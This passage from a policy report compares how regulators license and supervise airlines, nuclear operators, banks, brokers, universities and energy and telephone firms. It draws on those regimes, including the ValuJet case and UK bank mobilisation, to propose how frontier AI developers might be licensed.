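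ValuJet audited SabreTech in February 1996, with an FAA inspector present for about two hours. The audit found mostly minor faults, such as poorly labelled spray bottles, and ValuJet asked for a written reply within 30 days. It had not received one by the time of the crash. ValuJet's operations specifications required it to audit its suppliers at least once every 24 months, so the next audit was not due until 1998.

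SabreTech's workers had removed old oxygen generators, small devices that supply oxygen to passengers' masks, from the three planes. Five boxes of them went into the hold of Flight 592, where at least one generator started a fire. According to BTW Media, the NTSB identified three probable causes: SabreTech failed to prepare and label the generators properly, ValuJet failed to supervise its contractor, and the FAA failed to require smoke detection and fire suppression in that type of hold. The NTSB also listed weak FAA surveillance as a contributing failure.

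In August 1993, before ValuJet's first flight, the FAA approved the airline's policy of carrying no hazardous cargo. Yet the dispatcher on duty on the day of the crash believed that the airline could carry its own hazardous parts, as had the former senior vice president. An official who read ValuJet's manual in 1993 would have found nothing wrong with it, and could have discovered that staff disagreed about what it meant only by talking to them later.

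### The regulators' response

The FAA already knew that ValuJet had problems. According to Time's *Does Air Safety Have a Price?*, the airline had four incidents in the first five weeks of 1996, including a hard landing and a plane that skidded on ice. The FAA began a 120-day special review in February, and in a letter of 29 February it required ValuJet to get approval before adding aircraft or routes. Lopez reported in the aviation press that neither the FAA nor the airline disclosed this restriction at the time, and that ValuJet still planned to add 14 planes that year.

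Three days after the ValuJet crash, the head of the FAA told a Senate committee that when his agency called an airline safe, it was safe. FlightGlobal quoted him as saying, "There is no grey area." But the FAA had been restricting ValuJet's growth for more than two months because of doubts about its safety. The day after his testimony, he ordered a further 30-day investigation.

The review ended in June with an order under which ValuJet agreed to stop flying. The company called this "grossly unfair" (Los Angeles Times, 1996). ValuJet had to satisfy both offices again before it could resume flying. The FAA returned ValuJet's certificate at the end of August, after it had completed every item in the order. The changes included fewer outside contractors, a standard cockpit layout and a reorganised company (Los Angeles Times, *ValuJet Gets OK to Resume Some Flights*). Seven full-time FAA inspectors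 would supervise the airline, three more than before (Los Angeles Times, *ValuJet May Be Back in the Air Next Week*).

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order 96-9-36* (26 September 1996) found ValuJet fit again and attributed its earlier problems largely to rapid growth. ValuJet needed the FAA's permission to operate more than 15 aircraft, and it had to give the department 45 days' notice of any plan to do so. The limit had some effect, because the FAA refused a request to expand that December, according to CNNfn's *ValuJet expansion halted* (1996).

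The flight attendants' union objected that Robert Priddy and Lewis Jordan would still be running ValuJet. The department replied that running a troubled airline does not in itself make a manager unfit. ValuJet's managers had cooperated with the FAA and had made some improvements without being told to. The department contrasted them with Frank Lorenzo, the officer whose involvement had led it to reject ATX's application. Under his control, Eastern Air Lines had pressed pilots to fly planes they thought unsafe, and he could not name anything he had ever done to improve safety at his airlines.

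The ATX decision, which a court upheld, shows that officials can refuse an applicant on character. But officials had years of evidence about Lorenzo because he had already run two large airlines. They would have much less evidence about a founder with no history. They also faced heavy political pressure, with at least 125 members of Congress writing to oppose ATX, although this doesn't show that the decision was wrong.

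The department relied on the FAA for most of its judgement about ValuJet. It had never found an airline unfit because of doubts about an individual's approach to safety unless the FAA agreed. This is sensible, since the FAA has the inspectors. It also means that even when a separate office reviews a company's fitness again, its decision depends on evidence about how the company has operated.

### What one crash can prove

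ValuJet changed too much for its entry test to remain useful. The department had assessed a company about to fly two planes, and by 1996 it was 26 times as large. A stricter test in 1993 might not have helped, because several of the main problems did not yet exist. For example, ValuJet signed its long-term agreement with SabreTech nearly two years after it started flying.

The ValuJet case is weaker evidence that growth caused the crash. A small airline could also have hired SabreTech, and its cargo hold would have been no safer. The case also doesn't show that operating conditions work where entry tests fail. The crash happened even though the FAA had inspectors at ValuJet, had a special review under way and had limited the airline's expansion.

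A single case also cannot show how often entry tests fail. Nobody knows how many unsafe airlines never flew because they could not find the money or managers. Companies that an entry test keeps out have no accident record, so the test's benefits are much harder to see than its mistakes.

The ValuJet case supports limiting an airline's growth from the start. The FAA did not restrict ValuJet until it had around 50 aircraft, and limited it to 15 only after 110 people had died. A limit of 15 aircraft in 1993 would have brought the company back for review within its first year or so, when its new vice president was finding the poor maintenance records. The review might have missed them, but the airline could not have grown past 15 aircraft while it was under way.

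### Qualifying to run an American nuclear plant

Nuclear regulators ask an applicant similar questions over a longer period. The Atomic Energy Act allows the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to consider a company's technical and financial qualifications, character and citizenship. Under the NRC's established rules, a company that wants to build a reactor must show that it has the money for construction and fuel, or can reasonably expect to get it. To operate the reactor, it must estimate the costs for each of the first five years and explain how it will pay them.

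Electric utilities don't have to pass the financial test for operation because state regulators set their prices and generally let them recover their costs from customers. An independent company selling power at market prices has no such assurance, so it must show where its money will come from. The exemption makes sense as a judgement about risk, but it also means that a newcomer often faces a test that an established utility does not, which would count as a barrier to entry even under Stigler's narrow definition.

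The technical review covers the applicant's organisation, staff experience and training, and quality assurance system. The people who operate the reactor's controls also need personal licences. An AI regulator could require personal licences without licensing the whole company, for example for whoever can approve the release of a model.

A company can apply to the NRC in one stage or two. In the older, two-stage process, it gets a construction permit based on a preliminary design, builds the plant, and then applies for an operating licence. The company therefore risks spending the money before it knows whether it can operate the plant. The Long Island Lighting Company spent more than $5 billion on the Shoreham plant in New York, but a dispute over evacuation plans delayed the operating licence for years, and the plant never sold power commercially.

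The NRC created a combined licence in 1989 to reduce this risk. It authorises both construction and operation, and lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass, so the company knows the criteria before it builds. The NRC must find that the plant has met those criteria before the company loads fuel.

Even with a combined licence, the entry test can be years old by the time a reactor starts operating. The NRC granted combined licences for two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012 and allowed the first to load fuel in 2022. In between, Westinghouse, which had designed the reactors, went through bankruptcy.

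*Certified Safe*'s training authorization and deployment card resemble the two-stage process, because the developer gets permission to train before it knows whether it can release the model. A combined licence would suit investors better, but the regulator would have to write the final tests before training began. Nuclear engineers can write such tests in advance for a valve or a cooling pump, but nobody can yet do so for a model whose abilities will become clear only after training.

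In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to set an 18-month limit for deciding applications to build and operate new reactors, and to issue final revisions to its regulations by November 2026. In 2026 the NRC adopted Part 53, an optional set of rules for advanced reactors that is less tied to the water-cooled designs of older plants.

These changes keep the licence requirement but speed up the process, and a fixed deadline especially helps a start-up that is paying staff while it waits. They could weaken the entry test in practice if officials run out of time to investigate an unusual applicant. The Atomic Energy Act leaves much of the test's content to the NRC, so the agency can make the test lighter or stricter without a new law from Congress.

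### The British site licence

Britain puts more weight on the organisation. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, a company needs a site licence from the regulator, now the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), before installing or operating a reactor. The ONR examines whether the company has enough competent staff, understands the design it is buying, and can supervise its contractors. It also checks that the company, rather than a parent or supplier, will control what happens on the site.

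In 2022 the company planning the Sizewell C nuclear power station had met almost all the requirements for a licence, but Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) withheld it because the company's shareholders' agreement and ownership of the land were unsettled. The ONR granted the licence in 2024. It had already assessed the reactor design through a separate process for another British plant, Hinkley Point C, so the design did not hold up the licence.

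Every site licence comes with the same 36 standard conditions. Many of them require the company to make and carry out "adequate arrangements" for a subject such as training, maintenance, emergencies or changes to the plant. The company writes the arrangements, and the ONR judges whether they are adequate. If the ONR formally approves an arrangement, the company cannot change it without permission. Breaking a condition is a crime, and the ONR can also order the company to shut down part of the site.

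California's frontier AI law also lets companies write their own safety rules, but no official there can reject a rule for being too weak. The British approach keeps this flexibility but lets regulators reject weak rules. It depends on inspectors who understand the technology well enough to argue with the company's engineers.

Condition 36 requires the company to maintain adequate money and staff, and to control any reorganisation that could affect safety. The ONR examined largely the same things before granting the licence. A company that passed with 50 safety engineers and then dismissed 30 of them could break this condition long before anything went wrong at the plant.

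| | US airline | US nuclear plant | British nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on the company | Fitness finding by the Department of Transportation | Financial and technical qualification | Assessment of the organisation before the site licence |
| Check on the machine | Type certificate | Design review, sometimes certified in advance | Design assessment, partly in advance |
| Rules for operation | FAA regulations and operations specifications | NRC regulations and the terms of the licence | 36 standard conditions |
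| If the company changes | New fitness review | NRC approval for a transfer of control | Condition 36, and a new licence for a new operator |

The airline rules have the clearest division, with two offices granting two permissions. In the nuclear industry, a single regulator checks the company and issues a licence containing the operating conditions. All three systems still distinguish between a qualified company and a safe machine, and keep checking the company after it starts operating.

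### How much of this applies to AI

A limit on growth would be one of the easier ideas to borrow from airline licensing. A new developer could get permission to train models up to a set amount of computing power, and would need a fresh review to go further. It would not have to prove at the start that it could manage a company 26 times as large. But computing power is a less reliable measure for AI than the number of aircraft is for an airline, because some small models, such as o1-mini, are capable.

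Frontier AI developers also rely on contractors. A developer may train its models in another company's data centre, and a careless supplier could let thieves steal a model. The regulator could ask the developer to name the person responsible for each important supplier, as airline applicants name the person responsible for maintenance. ValuJet shows why the regulator would also need to check later whether that person was doing the job.

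The management test is harder to copy. Thousands of people have managed part of an airline, so a new airline can hire experienced managers. Far fewer have run a frontier AI project, and most of them work for a handful of companies. Requiring that experience would force new AI developers to recruit from their largest competitors. An AI regulator might do better to accept experience in related fields, such as computer security or the management of hazardous plants.

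Aviation and nuclear regulators also have decades of accidents and engineering standards to draw on. The FAA could give ValuJet a list of faults and return its certificate once they were fixed. ValuJet was grounded for over three months, much longer than Anthropic's models were unavailable in 2026, but it knew what it had to do. An AI regulator that could not write such a list would have to either keep a company closed indefinitely or let it reopen and rely on its promises.

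The largest difference is in what a suspension can achieve. When an airline stops flying, its planes stop being a danger to passengers. If an AI developer has already published a model's weights, or had them stolen, suspending its licence won't recover them. An AI developer may also do far more harm than an airline. The union cited a nuclear case when it asked the Department of Transportation to delay ValuJet's return, and the department answered that an airline accident would do far less harm than a nuclear one. It could therefore accept some risk of being wrong about ValuJet. If a mistake about an AI developer could do as much harm as a nuclear accident, the regulator has more reason to check the company before it trains a larger model instead of relying on a suspension afterwards.

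## Banks, brokers and universities

British regulators can let a new bank open before it is fully ready, because they limit it at first to £50,000 of deposits. The bank then has up to a year to finish hiring staff and building its systems before the regulators decide whether to lift the limit. It must keep meeting the conditions it met to get its licence, both during that year and for as long as it remains a bank.

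American brokers and English universities must also keep meeting much of their entry test after they open. In all three industries, the entry test and the later duties cover many of the same subjects, such as management, finances and internal controls. The main difference is that officials judge a newcomer by its plans and people, and an established institution by what it has done.

### The conditions on a British bank

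A new UK bank must satisfy two regulators. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, considers whether the bank is safe and sound. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) considers consumers, competition and the integrity of the financial system. The Bank of England's *How banks are authorised in the UK* explains that each regulator assesses applicants against its own "threshold conditions".

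One of the PRA's conditions is that a bank conducts its business prudently. To meet it, the bank needs enough capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses, and enough liquidity, meaning cash or assets it can quickly turn into cash.

The regulators also assess whether the people who will run the bank have the right skills and behaviour, and can later hold them to account for what they do or fail to do. Anthropic's 2026 framework includes a named accountable officer but no such assessment of that person beforehand.

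A bank must meet the threshold conditions at all times after authorisation. According to the Bank of England's *Life as an authorised bank (without restrictions)*, its risk controls must also develop as it grows. Controls that suit a bank with 1,000 customers may be inadequate when it has a million, even if nobody has weakened them. ValuJet's maintenance department similarly failed to keep up with the airline's growth.

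This approach gives officials a lot of discretion. The Bank of England's *New Bank Start-up Unit* describes assessment as case by case and subject to supervisory judgement. The regulators try to keep their demands proportionate to help competition, but they don't waive the threshold conditions for small banks. Applicants can read the conditions in advance, but they won't know exactly how much evidence will satisfy them.

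### Opening a bank in two stages

The regulators call the restricted licence "mobilisation". It is optional, and suits start-ups that need more time or money to finish building. The Bank of England stresses that a bank should use the period to complete its preparations rather than begin them. An applicant therefore has to do most of the work before it gets even a restricted licence:

| Subject | On the first day of mobilisation | Before the deposit limit goes |
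|---|---|---|
| Business plan | Complete | Complete |
| Capital and liquidity | Enough for the restricted period, often a lower requirement | Enough for full operation |
| Funding | Secured for the restricted period | Secured for the next 12 months |
| Leadership | Chair, chief executive and one other executive, usually for finance | All senior managers, and normally at least two independent directors |
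| Risk controls | Nearly final, with the necessary controls working | Complete |
| Plan for recovering from a crisis | Nearly final | Complete, with an analysis of how the bank could close while solvent |
| Computer systems | An outline of how the bank will build and test them | Built and tested |
| Outside suppliers | An outline, with the suppliers identified | Complete |
| Policies and procedures | Not required, though regulators like to see some early drafts | Complete |

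The bank also needs a mobilisation plan that its board has approved. The regulators list in the authorisation letter what the bank must finish. The bank then sends them progress reports and monthly copies of its board papers.

The bank has about nine of the twelve months for building, because it must apply to have the limit lifted at least three months before the period ends. The Bank of England finds that new banks often underestimate how long building takes, especially for computer systems. If a bank misses the deadline or falls short of the standard, the regulators may take away its authorisation.

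The bank also cannot spend its required capital on getting ready. Suppose, using invented figures, that it must hold £2 million in capital during mobilisation and expects to spend £10 million on staff and systems. It needs £12 million, plus a margin for delays, and can take almost no deposits during that time.

A licensed bank can more easily attract the people and money it needs, because investors, recruits and suppliers may hesitate to commit to a company that might never get permission to trade. Griffin, a bank that got approval to leave mobilisation in February 2024, says in *What does authorised with restrictions mean* that mobilisation gave it time to connect to other systems, which it could not do before authorisation.

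A restricted bank can still do some business. MoneyAge's *Recognise Bank confirms removal of deposit restrictions by PRA* reports that the bank started making unregulated commercial loans at the end of 2020, before the regulators lifted its deposit limit. By the time the limit was lifted, it had raised £54 million from investors. The limit meant that depositors had almost nothing at stake, but the bank could still risk its investors' money.

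By the end of mobilisation, the regulators know whether the bank carried out its plan, and they treat this as a sign of how well it is run. They may also discover unforeseen problems with its governance or culture, which the bank has to fix before it can leave mobilisation.

This evidence is limited because a bank on probation has strong reason to behave well, and with only £50,000 of deposits it cannot show how it would cope with a rush of withdrawals. The PRA seems to recognise this, as *Non-systemic UK banks*, its statement on new and growing banks, still counts a bank as new for 12 months after full authorisation.

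### How an American broker gets in

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), Hassabis's model for an AI standards body, must admit a brokerage firm before it can deal with the investing public. FINRA's *Guidance for New Member Applications (NMA)* (2025) calls for a detailed business plan explaining how the applicant will complete a typical trade and earn its money, what proportion of its customers will be ordinary investors, and how many people and offices it expects to have in its first year.

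FINRA judges the application against 14 standards in FINRA's *1014. Department Decision*. They fall roughly into these groups:

- the past conduct of the firm and the people connected with it
- contracts, premises and communication systems
- capital and financial controls
- supervision, compliance procedures, record-keeping and staff training
- an accurate application, the necessary licences, and no sign that the firm may try to evade the rules

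If an applicant meets all 14 standards for admission, FINRA must admit it. FINRA cannot refuse an applicant on the grounds that there are already enough brokers, so applicants face a fitness test but no need test. If an applicant fails any of the standards, FINRA can refuse it or admit it with restrictions.

Some of the standards are quite exact. Each supervisor needs at least one year of direct experience in the subject they will supervise, or two years of related experience. The second option would also suit AI newcomers. Others leave more to judgement, such as the requirement that a supervisory system prevent and detect violations "to the extent practicable".

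FINRA can also require more capital than the federal minimum. One amount it considers is what the firm would need to cover its expenses, after revenue, for at least 12 months. A broker that expects $5 million of expenses and $3 million of revenue over 12 months would need $2 million. The airline formula, which counts three months of expenses and ignores revenue, would require $1.25 million. FINRA's calculation depends on a revenue forecast that it and the firm have to agree on, so the airline formula would be easier to apply to an AI developer that has never sold anything.

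When assessing character, FINRA presumes that it should reject a firm's application if, for example, a regulator has refused someone at the firm a licence or a court has convicted them of a crime other than a minor traffic offence. The firm can overcome this presumption by showing that it meets the standards anyway. This puts the burden of proof on the firm without imposing a lifetime ban, but it gives officials little help in judging a founder with no history.

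FINRA must normally decide on an application within 30 days of the interview or of receiving the last documents. After 180 days without a decision, the applicant can ask FINRA's board to intervene. If FINRA refuses the application, it must identify the standard the applicant failed. Anthropic had none of these protections during its negotiations in June 2026.

### Limits on a new broker, and when it must apply again

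Any restriction FINRA places on an applicant must address a specific concern about that applicant, and FINRA must explain how. FINRA's *Membership Decision* gives the example of a firm that wants to be a market maker, which means standing ready to buy and sell particular securities. If the firm has too little money or too few qualified traders, FINRA can approve it for fewer securities than it requested.

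The firm signs a membership agreement in which it promises to obey any restriction and to seek approval for certain later changes. The restriction also binds anyone who takes over the firm. To have it removed, the firm must show that circumstances have changed and explain why the restriction is no longer necessary.

A broker must also apply again before a material change in its business. Under FINRA's *1011. Definitions*, material changes include underwriting, market making or acting as a dealer for the first time, and any new activity that needs more capital. FINRA's *1017. Application for Approval of Change in Ownership, Control, or Business Operations* normally requires the firm to wait for a decision before going ahead. FINRA in effect repeats the entry test, deciding whether the firm would still meet the 14 admission standards after the change.

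Growth alone can also require a firm to apply again. FINRA's *IM-1011-1. Safe Harbor for Business Expansions* sets out how much a firm can grow in 12 months without applying. A firm with up to ten salespeople can add ten more, and a larger one can add ten or 30 per cent, whichever is greater. A firm with up to five offices can open three more. Beyond these limits, the firm should ask FINRA whether it needs to apply. ValuJet grew from two aircraft to ten in about five months. If the office limit had applied to aircraft, it could have grown only to five in its first year without asking its regulator.

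Because the growth limits reset every year, a firm with 100 salespeople that grew by 30 per cent a year could have about 370 after five years without ever facing a new review. A limit on total size, like the one the FAA put on ValuJet after its crash, would prevent this. FINRA can write such a limit into a firm's agreement, and the yearly allowance then doesn't apply. A firm also loses the allowance if it or one of its managers has had certain disciplinary findings in the past five years.

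FINRA is less strict about new owners. A firm must apply at least 30 days before anyone acquires a quarter of its shares, but the sale can go ahead before FINRA decides. According to FINRA's *Changes of Ownership or Control*, new owners who fail the review cannot conduct business and must reverse the sale. Reversing the sale works for shares because the buyer can return them, but it would work badly for an AI developer if the buyer had already copied its models.

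FINRA's definition of the people it examines also includes anyone who controls a firm indirectly. It could therefore still cover an unfit owner who put his son in charge, as at Chester City, but secretly kept control. Officials would have to discover that control, which is harder than checking a name against a list. The rules don't show how well FINRA uses the information it can consider.

### Two sets of conditions for English universities

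The Office for Students (OfS), which regulates higher education in England, calls its scheme "registration". But it can refuse an applicant on the merits, so by the usual test the scheme is closer to licensing. A college can teach without registering, but its students then cannot get government loans, which many would need to afford to study there.

English law explicitly separates entry conditions from operating conditions for universities and colleges. The *Higher Education and Research Act 2017* requires the Office for Students (OfS) to publish a list of initial conditions, which apply when an institution registers, and a list of general ongoing conditions, which apply for as long as it stays registered. The regulator's *Registration with the OfS* describes a further type, specific ongoing conditions, which the OfS can impose on a single institution after assessing its risks. These resemble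 the restrictions in a broker's agreement.

The conditions on teaching quality show how the two lists fit together. Under the Office for Students' (OfS) *Securing student success*, an applicant needs credible plans for complying with three of the ongoing quality conditions from the day it registers, and the capacity and resources to carry them out. The ongoing conditions then apply to the teaching itself. The OfS's *Your quality plan and supporting evidence* explains that the regulator tests the credibility of plans because an applicant may have no track record, such as exam results, to check.

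In August 2025 the OfS replaced several of its entry conditions, for much the same reason. The Office for Students' *Reforms to OfS registration requirements* (2025) observes that current applicants are less likely to have a strong track record than those that registered when the system began. The changes took effect on 28 August:

- Condition C5 requires that there be no evidence that the applicant treats students unfairly, for example through misleading information or one-sided contracts.
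- E7 requires a set of governing documents and a five-year business plan.
- E8 requires arrangements against fraud and the misuse of public money. An applicant that has received public money in the past five years normally needs a satisfactory record as well.
- E9 requires key individuals to have enough knowledge and expertise, and those in charge to be fit and proper people.

The Office for Students (OfS) used to rely on applicants' own assessments of their governance. It now reads the governing documents itself and interviews the people who will run the institution. One concern raised during the consultation was that an institution unable to govern itself might pass by submitting documents that only looked right. The OfS warned that outside consultants can hide a lack of knowledge among an applicant's leaders, which causes problems after registration. Interviews can expose this, since a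 chief executive who cannot explain the business plan probably did not write it.

Detailed plans are more useful than long ones. Three of the 11 respondents on this point objected to the OfS's five-year planning period because they found it hard to forecast beyond the second year. The OfS kept it, partly because new institutions already have to produce five years of financial forecasts. The objection would be much stronger for frontier AI, because a developer could hardly describe in any detail the models it would be training five years later.

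The OfS also decided to check at entry whether an institution has the structure and capacity to meet the ongoing conditions, rather than compare every governing document with them line by line. This saves work for both sides, but an institution can enter with documents that break a rule it must obey from its first day, unless the fault is serious enough for an official to notice.

### When newcomers face the stricter test

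Separate lists of entry tests and operating conditions let a regulator raise the entry standard without changing the rules for existing institutions. After August 2025, a new college had to show that it did not treat students unfairly. Existing universities still only had to meet an older condition, which requires "due regard" to guidance on consumer protection. Wonkhe, a higher education website, objected that students at established universities would not get the same protection.

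The OfS accepted that the requirements differed but did not think this justified a delay. It said it would probably review the ongoing rules on management and governance later. A newcomer without a track record may be riskier than a university that has taught for decades, which would justify more questions at entry. That argument is weaker for rules on fairness to students, since an old university can write a one-sided contract as easily as a new college can. Where the stricter condition costs new colleges money, it is a barrier to entry even in Stigler's narrow sense.

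Delay can also be a barrier. IHE (2025), a sector body, warned that reading more documents could slow a process that was already late and keep out credible institutions. The OfS answered that poor applications caused most of the delays. It also introduced a 12-month ban on reapplying after a refusal, for applications made from January 2026. It had proposed 18 months but shortened the ban because the longer wait could affect several intakes of students and threaten an applicant's finances.

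Before refusing an application, the OfS issues a provisional refusal and gives the applicant 28 days to reply. Even so, a year's ban on reapplying would be severe for an AI start-up, because its technology could be out of date before it could reapply. A shorter ban, or one that ended when the start-up had fixed the fault, would still discourage careless applications.

Separate lists also make it easier to remove duplicate rules. *FE's duplicate degree-rules headache eased by OfS* (Mellor, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the OfS dropped five conditions for further education colleges applying to register and four ongoing conditions for colleges already registered. These conditions overlapped with rules the Department for Education already imposed. An AI regulator could likewise drop security conditions for a developer whose security another agency had already checked, as long as that agency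 kept checking.

### What officials can judge on paper

| | British bank | American broker | English university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents at entry | Business plan, capital, risk controls | Business plan, contracts, written procedures | Governing documents, five-year plan, student contracts |
| Evidence about people | Assessment of senior managers | Interview, disciplinary history, supervisors' experience | Interviews, fit and proper checks |
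| Evidence from operating | Progress during mobilisation, then supervision | Operations since a restriction began | Compliance with ongoing conditions |
| What reopens the entry question | A major change of plan during mobilisation, or a request to lift the limit | A new kind of business, a change of control, or a request to lift a restriction | An application for a different category of registration |

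Documents can settle whether a firm has money in the bank, a contract with a supplier or a director with the power to stop a project, but they are poor evidence that staff will follow a procedure when it is inconvenient. An interview can reveal whether a manager understands the procedure, but not whether they plan to ignore it. To judge whether staff will follow it, officials need a record of how the firm has behaved.

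A licensing law for AI could therefore cover a subject such as security in both the entry test and the operating conditions, and require different evidence each time. Before training, the developer would show its building, its access controls and its head of security. A year later, it would show who had entered the building, which alarms had gone off and what staff had done about them. The law would cover the same subject twice, but the second check can find faults that the first could not.

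The British banking model suits a risk that changes as the firm grows, because a single standard applies throughout and officials can act when a firm falls below it. The university model shows applicants more clearly which requirements they must meet before opening. However, its entry tests and operating conditions can diverge over time, leaving newcomers held to a standard that established firms have never met. This risk is considerable in AI, where the established firms are few, rich and able to lobby.

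### A restricted licence for an AI developer

No AI law has adopted mobilisation, so how it would apply to a developer with no deployed model has to be inferred. The developer could train models only up to a set size, as under an airline-style growth limit, but it also could not release them to the public. It could use the licence to raise money and hire staff, and would apply for full permission once it had a working model and a year's record.

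The order of preparation would have to change. A new bank can leave its computer systems as an outline on the first day because it holds almost no deposits. A developer could not leave its security until later, because thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone has released it. On the first day the developer would need:

- a chief executive and heads of finance and security whom officials had interviewed
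- enough money for the restricted period, including the cost of keeping its models secure
- a working system for protecting models and controlling who can use them
- a tested procedure for stopping a training run
- a plan for its models if the company failed or lost its licence

The developer could finish other work later, such as monitoring customers for misuse, handling their complaints and setting terms of use, because this work matters only once it has customers. In the meantime, it might also earn some money by selling a service built on another company's model, much as Recognise Bank made loans before it could take many deposits.

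The hardest choice would be what limit to set. The £50,000 cap works because it also limits how much depositors can lose. A cap on training compute wouldn't limit the harm a model could do, and even an unreleased model can do harm. The regulator might therefore need additional limits, such as keeping unreleased agents off the open internet, and tests during training, with work stopping if a model proved more dangerous than expected.

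At the end of the period, officials could check how far outside testers had got in trying to steal the model, whether the developer had reported its own mistakes promptly, and how closely its work matched the plan it had submitted. A missed deadline would not prove much, since new banks miss them too, but officials would have a good reason to refuse a developer that had trained a larger model than it promised without telling them.

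The regulator could still learn little from this record about how the developer would handle a much more capable model, just as a small bank's record reveals little about a large bank. The regulator could borrow FINRA's approach and require a new application before the developer released a model's weights for the first time, sold its first autonomous agents or trained beyond its limit. It should probably be stricter than FINRA about changes of control and make the buyer wait until officials had decided.

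A failed AI developer would be harder to wind down than a failed bank. A restricted bank that closes has at most £50,000 in deposits to return, but a failed developer would leave behind models that a creditor might want to sell. Before leaving mobilisation, British banks have to analyse how they would close in an orderly way. A developer would need to plan earlier, settling who would keep or delete its models before it trained the first one.

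A fixed 12-month period might also suit AI developers badly. Banks already find it short, and a developer that had to wait for chips could run out of time through no fault of its own. Tying the period to one training run and its tests would be fairer, but the period would still need a final date so that a developer couldn't stay under the lighter rules for years.

The restricted licence would help only newcomers, because established developers already have models in use. If the law let them keep operating without applying for a licence, a start-up would have to pass checks on its managers and security that its largest competitors never faced. The legislature could avoid this by giving existing developers the same period to reach the full standard and restricting any that missed the deadline.

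## Telephone companies and energy retailers

Ofgem, which regulates energy companies in Great Britain, tightened its entry test for new suppliers in July 2019 but did not bring in tougher financial rules for existing ones until January 2021. Gas prices began to climb soon afterwards, and 29 suppliers failed between July 2021 and May 2022. According to the National Audit Office's *The energy supplier market* (2022), the failures would cost energy customers about £2.7 billion, excluding the largest, Bulb Energy.

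A company can sell electricity or phone calls without owning much, because it can pay to use someone else's wires. Many firms could therefore enter these businesses, and governments have disagreed about how difficult entry should be. American states test a newcomer's technical, managerial and financial capacity, but a federal law limits what they can demand of telephone companies. The European Union has largely abolished the entry test for telephone companies. Britain kept a licence for energy suppliers but for years required very little of applicants.

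### What Texas asks of an electricity retailer

An electricity retailer in Texas buys power from generators and sells it to homes and businesses. Under the Texas Utilities Code's *Certification of Retail Electric Providers*, it cannot trade until the state's Public Utility Commission certifies it. The retailer must show that it has the financial and technical resources to provide continuous and reliable service, and the managerial and technical ability to supply customers as their contracts require. The commission "shall issue" a certificate to an applicant that shows this and meets a few further requirements. It therefore applies a fitness test and cannot reject a qualified applicant on the grounds that Texas already has enough retailers.

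Illinois uses nearly the same wording for telephone companies, which must show sufficient technical, financial and managerial resources and abilities. An applicant can learn little from such phrases until a regulator decides what counts as proof.

In Texas, energy retailers prove their managerial ability largely through experience. Harbor Compliance's *50-State Energy Licensing Compliance Guide* lists at least 15 years in the competitive energy industry and five years in risk management. Outside consultants can supply this experience, which makes entry easier for a new company but weakens the test, as England's universities regulator warned.

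The technical test includes a practical trial. *Competitive Retailer / Retail Electric Provider Qualification Process*, published by the Texas power line company CenterPoint Energy, refers retailers to the grid operator's transaction testing. In these tests, a retailer exchanges trial messages with the rest of the market, for example about a customer who is switching supplier. An official can learn more from this than from a written plan, because the tests show whether the computer system handles the messages correctly.

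The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Substantive Rules Applicable to Electric Service Providers* (2009) let a company pass the financial test with an investment-grade credit rating (at least BBB- from Standard & Poor's or the equivalent), a guarantor with such a rating, or a net worth of at least $100 million and limited debt. A smaller company needed $1 million of shareholders' equity to get its certificate and a $500,000 letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay) to keep it. Until it had served customers for two years, it could not make payments to its owners that would take its equity below $1 million. Retailers also had to protect customers' deposits, for example by holding them in a separate account.

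The Texas rules thus required one kind of financial proof from small companies at entry and another afterwards. The certificates don't expire, but Climate Solutions Law, a legal blog, notes that retailers must maintain their certification and file annual and semi-annual reports. Texas applies the full test to companies that sell to the public, while the Texas Administrative Code's *Certification, Licensing and Registration* has only registration rules for power generators, wholesale marketers and brokers.

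A fixed letter of credit protects customers less as a retailer grows. It is also small compared with the losses a retailer can suffer. In February 2021 a winter storm pushed the wholesale price of electricity in Texas to its legal maximum of $9,000 per megawatt-hour for several days. At that price, a $500,000 letter of credit covers about 56 megawatt-hours, roughly what four Texas households use in a year. Griddy, a certified retailer, could not pay the grid operator and lost its right to operate in the market.

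### Section 253 and the rules that keep firms out

American states used to grant local telephone companies monopolies. Congress ended this in 1996 with section 253 of the Communications Act, which the Department of Justice's *FCC v. Missouri Municipal League* describes as abolishing all the state laws that created exclusive franchises. The section also covers less obvious obstacles, because under the U.S. Code's *47 USC 253* no state or local requirement may "prohibit or have the effect of prohibiting" any entity's ability to provide a telecommunications service.

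Section 253 makes an exception for state rules that are "competitively neutral" and necessary to protect public safety, consumers' rights, the quality of service or universal access to it. If a rule breaks the section and the exception doesn't apply, the federal regulator, the FCC, must override it after giving notice and a chance for public comment.

A court can therefore uphold an expensive safety rule while acknowledging that it affects entry. The court first asks whether the rule keeps firms out, which is close to Bain's idea of a barrier, and then whether the state has a good enough reason for the rule and treats competitors alike.

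In 1997 the FCC overrode a Wyoming rule that let the state's smaller telephone companies block any competitor in their territory until 2005. The rule was a need test in which the incumbent decided whether a competitor was needed. That year the FCC also struck down a Texas requirement that certain new telephone companies build networks across their service areas by set deadlines. The requirement applied after a company had entered, but the cost of meeting it could keep companies from entering. Congress does, however, generally let a state require a newcomer to offer service throughout a rural telephone company's area.

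Section 253 doesn't stop states from barring their own cities from providing telephone service. Texas barred its cities from holding telephone certificates, and the city of Abilene argued that a city was an "entity" protected by the section. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in 1999, and the Supreme Court took the same view in a Missouri case in 2004.

### The payphones of Huntington Park

The leading case on hidden barriers concerned payphones in Huntington Park, a small city in California. In October 1994 the city signed a five-year contract with one company for the phones on its pavements. Two months later it ordered other companies to remove 70 to 80 phones that had no permit. In 1996 it banned payphones outdoors on private property in the business district, and within ten feet of a building's entrance. Other companies could still put phones farther inside buildings or ask the city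 for a pavement contract. The city said the ban was meant to reduce crime.

The California Payphone Association asked the FCC to override the ban. In 1997 the FCC considered whether the ban "materially inhibits or limits" the ability of an actual or potential competitor to compete in a "fair and balanced legal and regulatory environment". It decided that the association had not proved this and left the ban in place. The ban applied to every company, and nobody could show that the city had rejected a firm proposal for more pavement phones. The majority also wanted figures for how much revenue indoor phones could earn and how much they needed to break even.

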